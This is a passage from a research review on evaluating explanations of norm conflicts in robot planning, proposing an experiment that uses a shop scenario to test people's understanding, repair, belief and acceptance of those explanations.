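The ratings show that people felt they understood the robot, but nobody asked them to predict what it would do or to identify which norms conflicted. One of the five dialogues was about the impossible request to buy everything. But neither the full version nor the vague one gave the prices or the amount of money available, so the comparison can't show whether stating the cause would have helped.

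Researchers can also estimate readability with a formula, which is cheaper than recruiting participants. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs. Their explanations of degree plans scored about 21 years, well beyond what a student choosing first-degree subjects would have. The score was about 21 whether or not the language model received the graph of reasons, so including more of the conflict didn't make the text harder by this measure. But the index doesn't measure whether a student would understand why the subjects have to come in a particular order.

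### Testing facts and witness plans

Repair is the best measured of the four outcomes. Eifler and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues measured how well people chose between conflicting goals, and the two SLEEC studies measured how quickly or how often experts corrected rules. None of these studies separately tested whether people could identify the clash or measured whether they believed that no compliant plan existed. Kasenberg and colleagues' question about trust comes closest to measuring acceptance, but a person can trust a robot in general and still object to a particular choice.

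An experiment could measure all four while testing whether facts and witness plans improve on a minimal conflict alone. It could randomly assign people to one of four explanations of the money conflict:

| Version | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| Conflict alone | The robot can't bring the item home, avoid stealing and leave the emergency money untouched. |
| With facts | The same, plus the price of 20 and the 10 in the purse. |
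| With witness plans | The same as the conflict alone, plus three plans: leave with nothing, steal the item, or pay with the emergency money. |
| With both | The conflict, the facts and the three plans, plus a fourth plan in which the robot has 20 in the purse and keeps all three norms. |

All participants should first read the same description of the shop, with the price and the contents of the purse among many irrelevant details. Otherwise, participants whose explanation included those facts might do better only because they had more information. The experiment would also need several scenarios besides the shop, since Eifler and colleagues got different results from different tasks.

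An experiment can test whether people understand a clash by changing the situation and asking whether the robot could now keep the clashing norms. Someone who understands the money conflict should say yes if the price falls to 10, and no if the shop stays open an hour longer. This is a better test than asking people to list the clashing norms, which would show only whether they could copy them from the explanation.

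To test whether people can repair a conflict, researchers could ask them to change the norms or the facts, then use a planner to check and record whether the robot can comply. Participants should first say which norms matter most to them, so that the researchers can also record whether they gave up something important unnecessarily.

Belief is harder to measure because a persuasive explanation can be wrong, so some scenarios should contain a mistake. For example, the planner might use an old price of 20 although the shop's description now lists the item at 10. A good explanation would make people more confident that no plan complies when that is true, and less confident when it is false. Listing the facts should help, because people could notice the wrong price. People who saw only the three norms would have to work out what the planner had assumed.

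To measure acceptance, researchers could ask participants to judge two robots facing the same conflict, one that comes home with nothing and one that steals the item. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept the theft, it may be working as an excuse. The witness plans are particularly risky because one of them is the theft, and some people may take it as a suggestion.

The researchers should include people who barely read the explanation in every group's results, to avoid the selection problem in the 2022 experiment. They should also record reading time, because adding facts and plans makes the explanation longer. A fifth group could see all five norms and a statement that the robot can't keep them all. Comparing this group with the one that sees only the conflicting norms would test whether leaving out the irrelevant norms helps.
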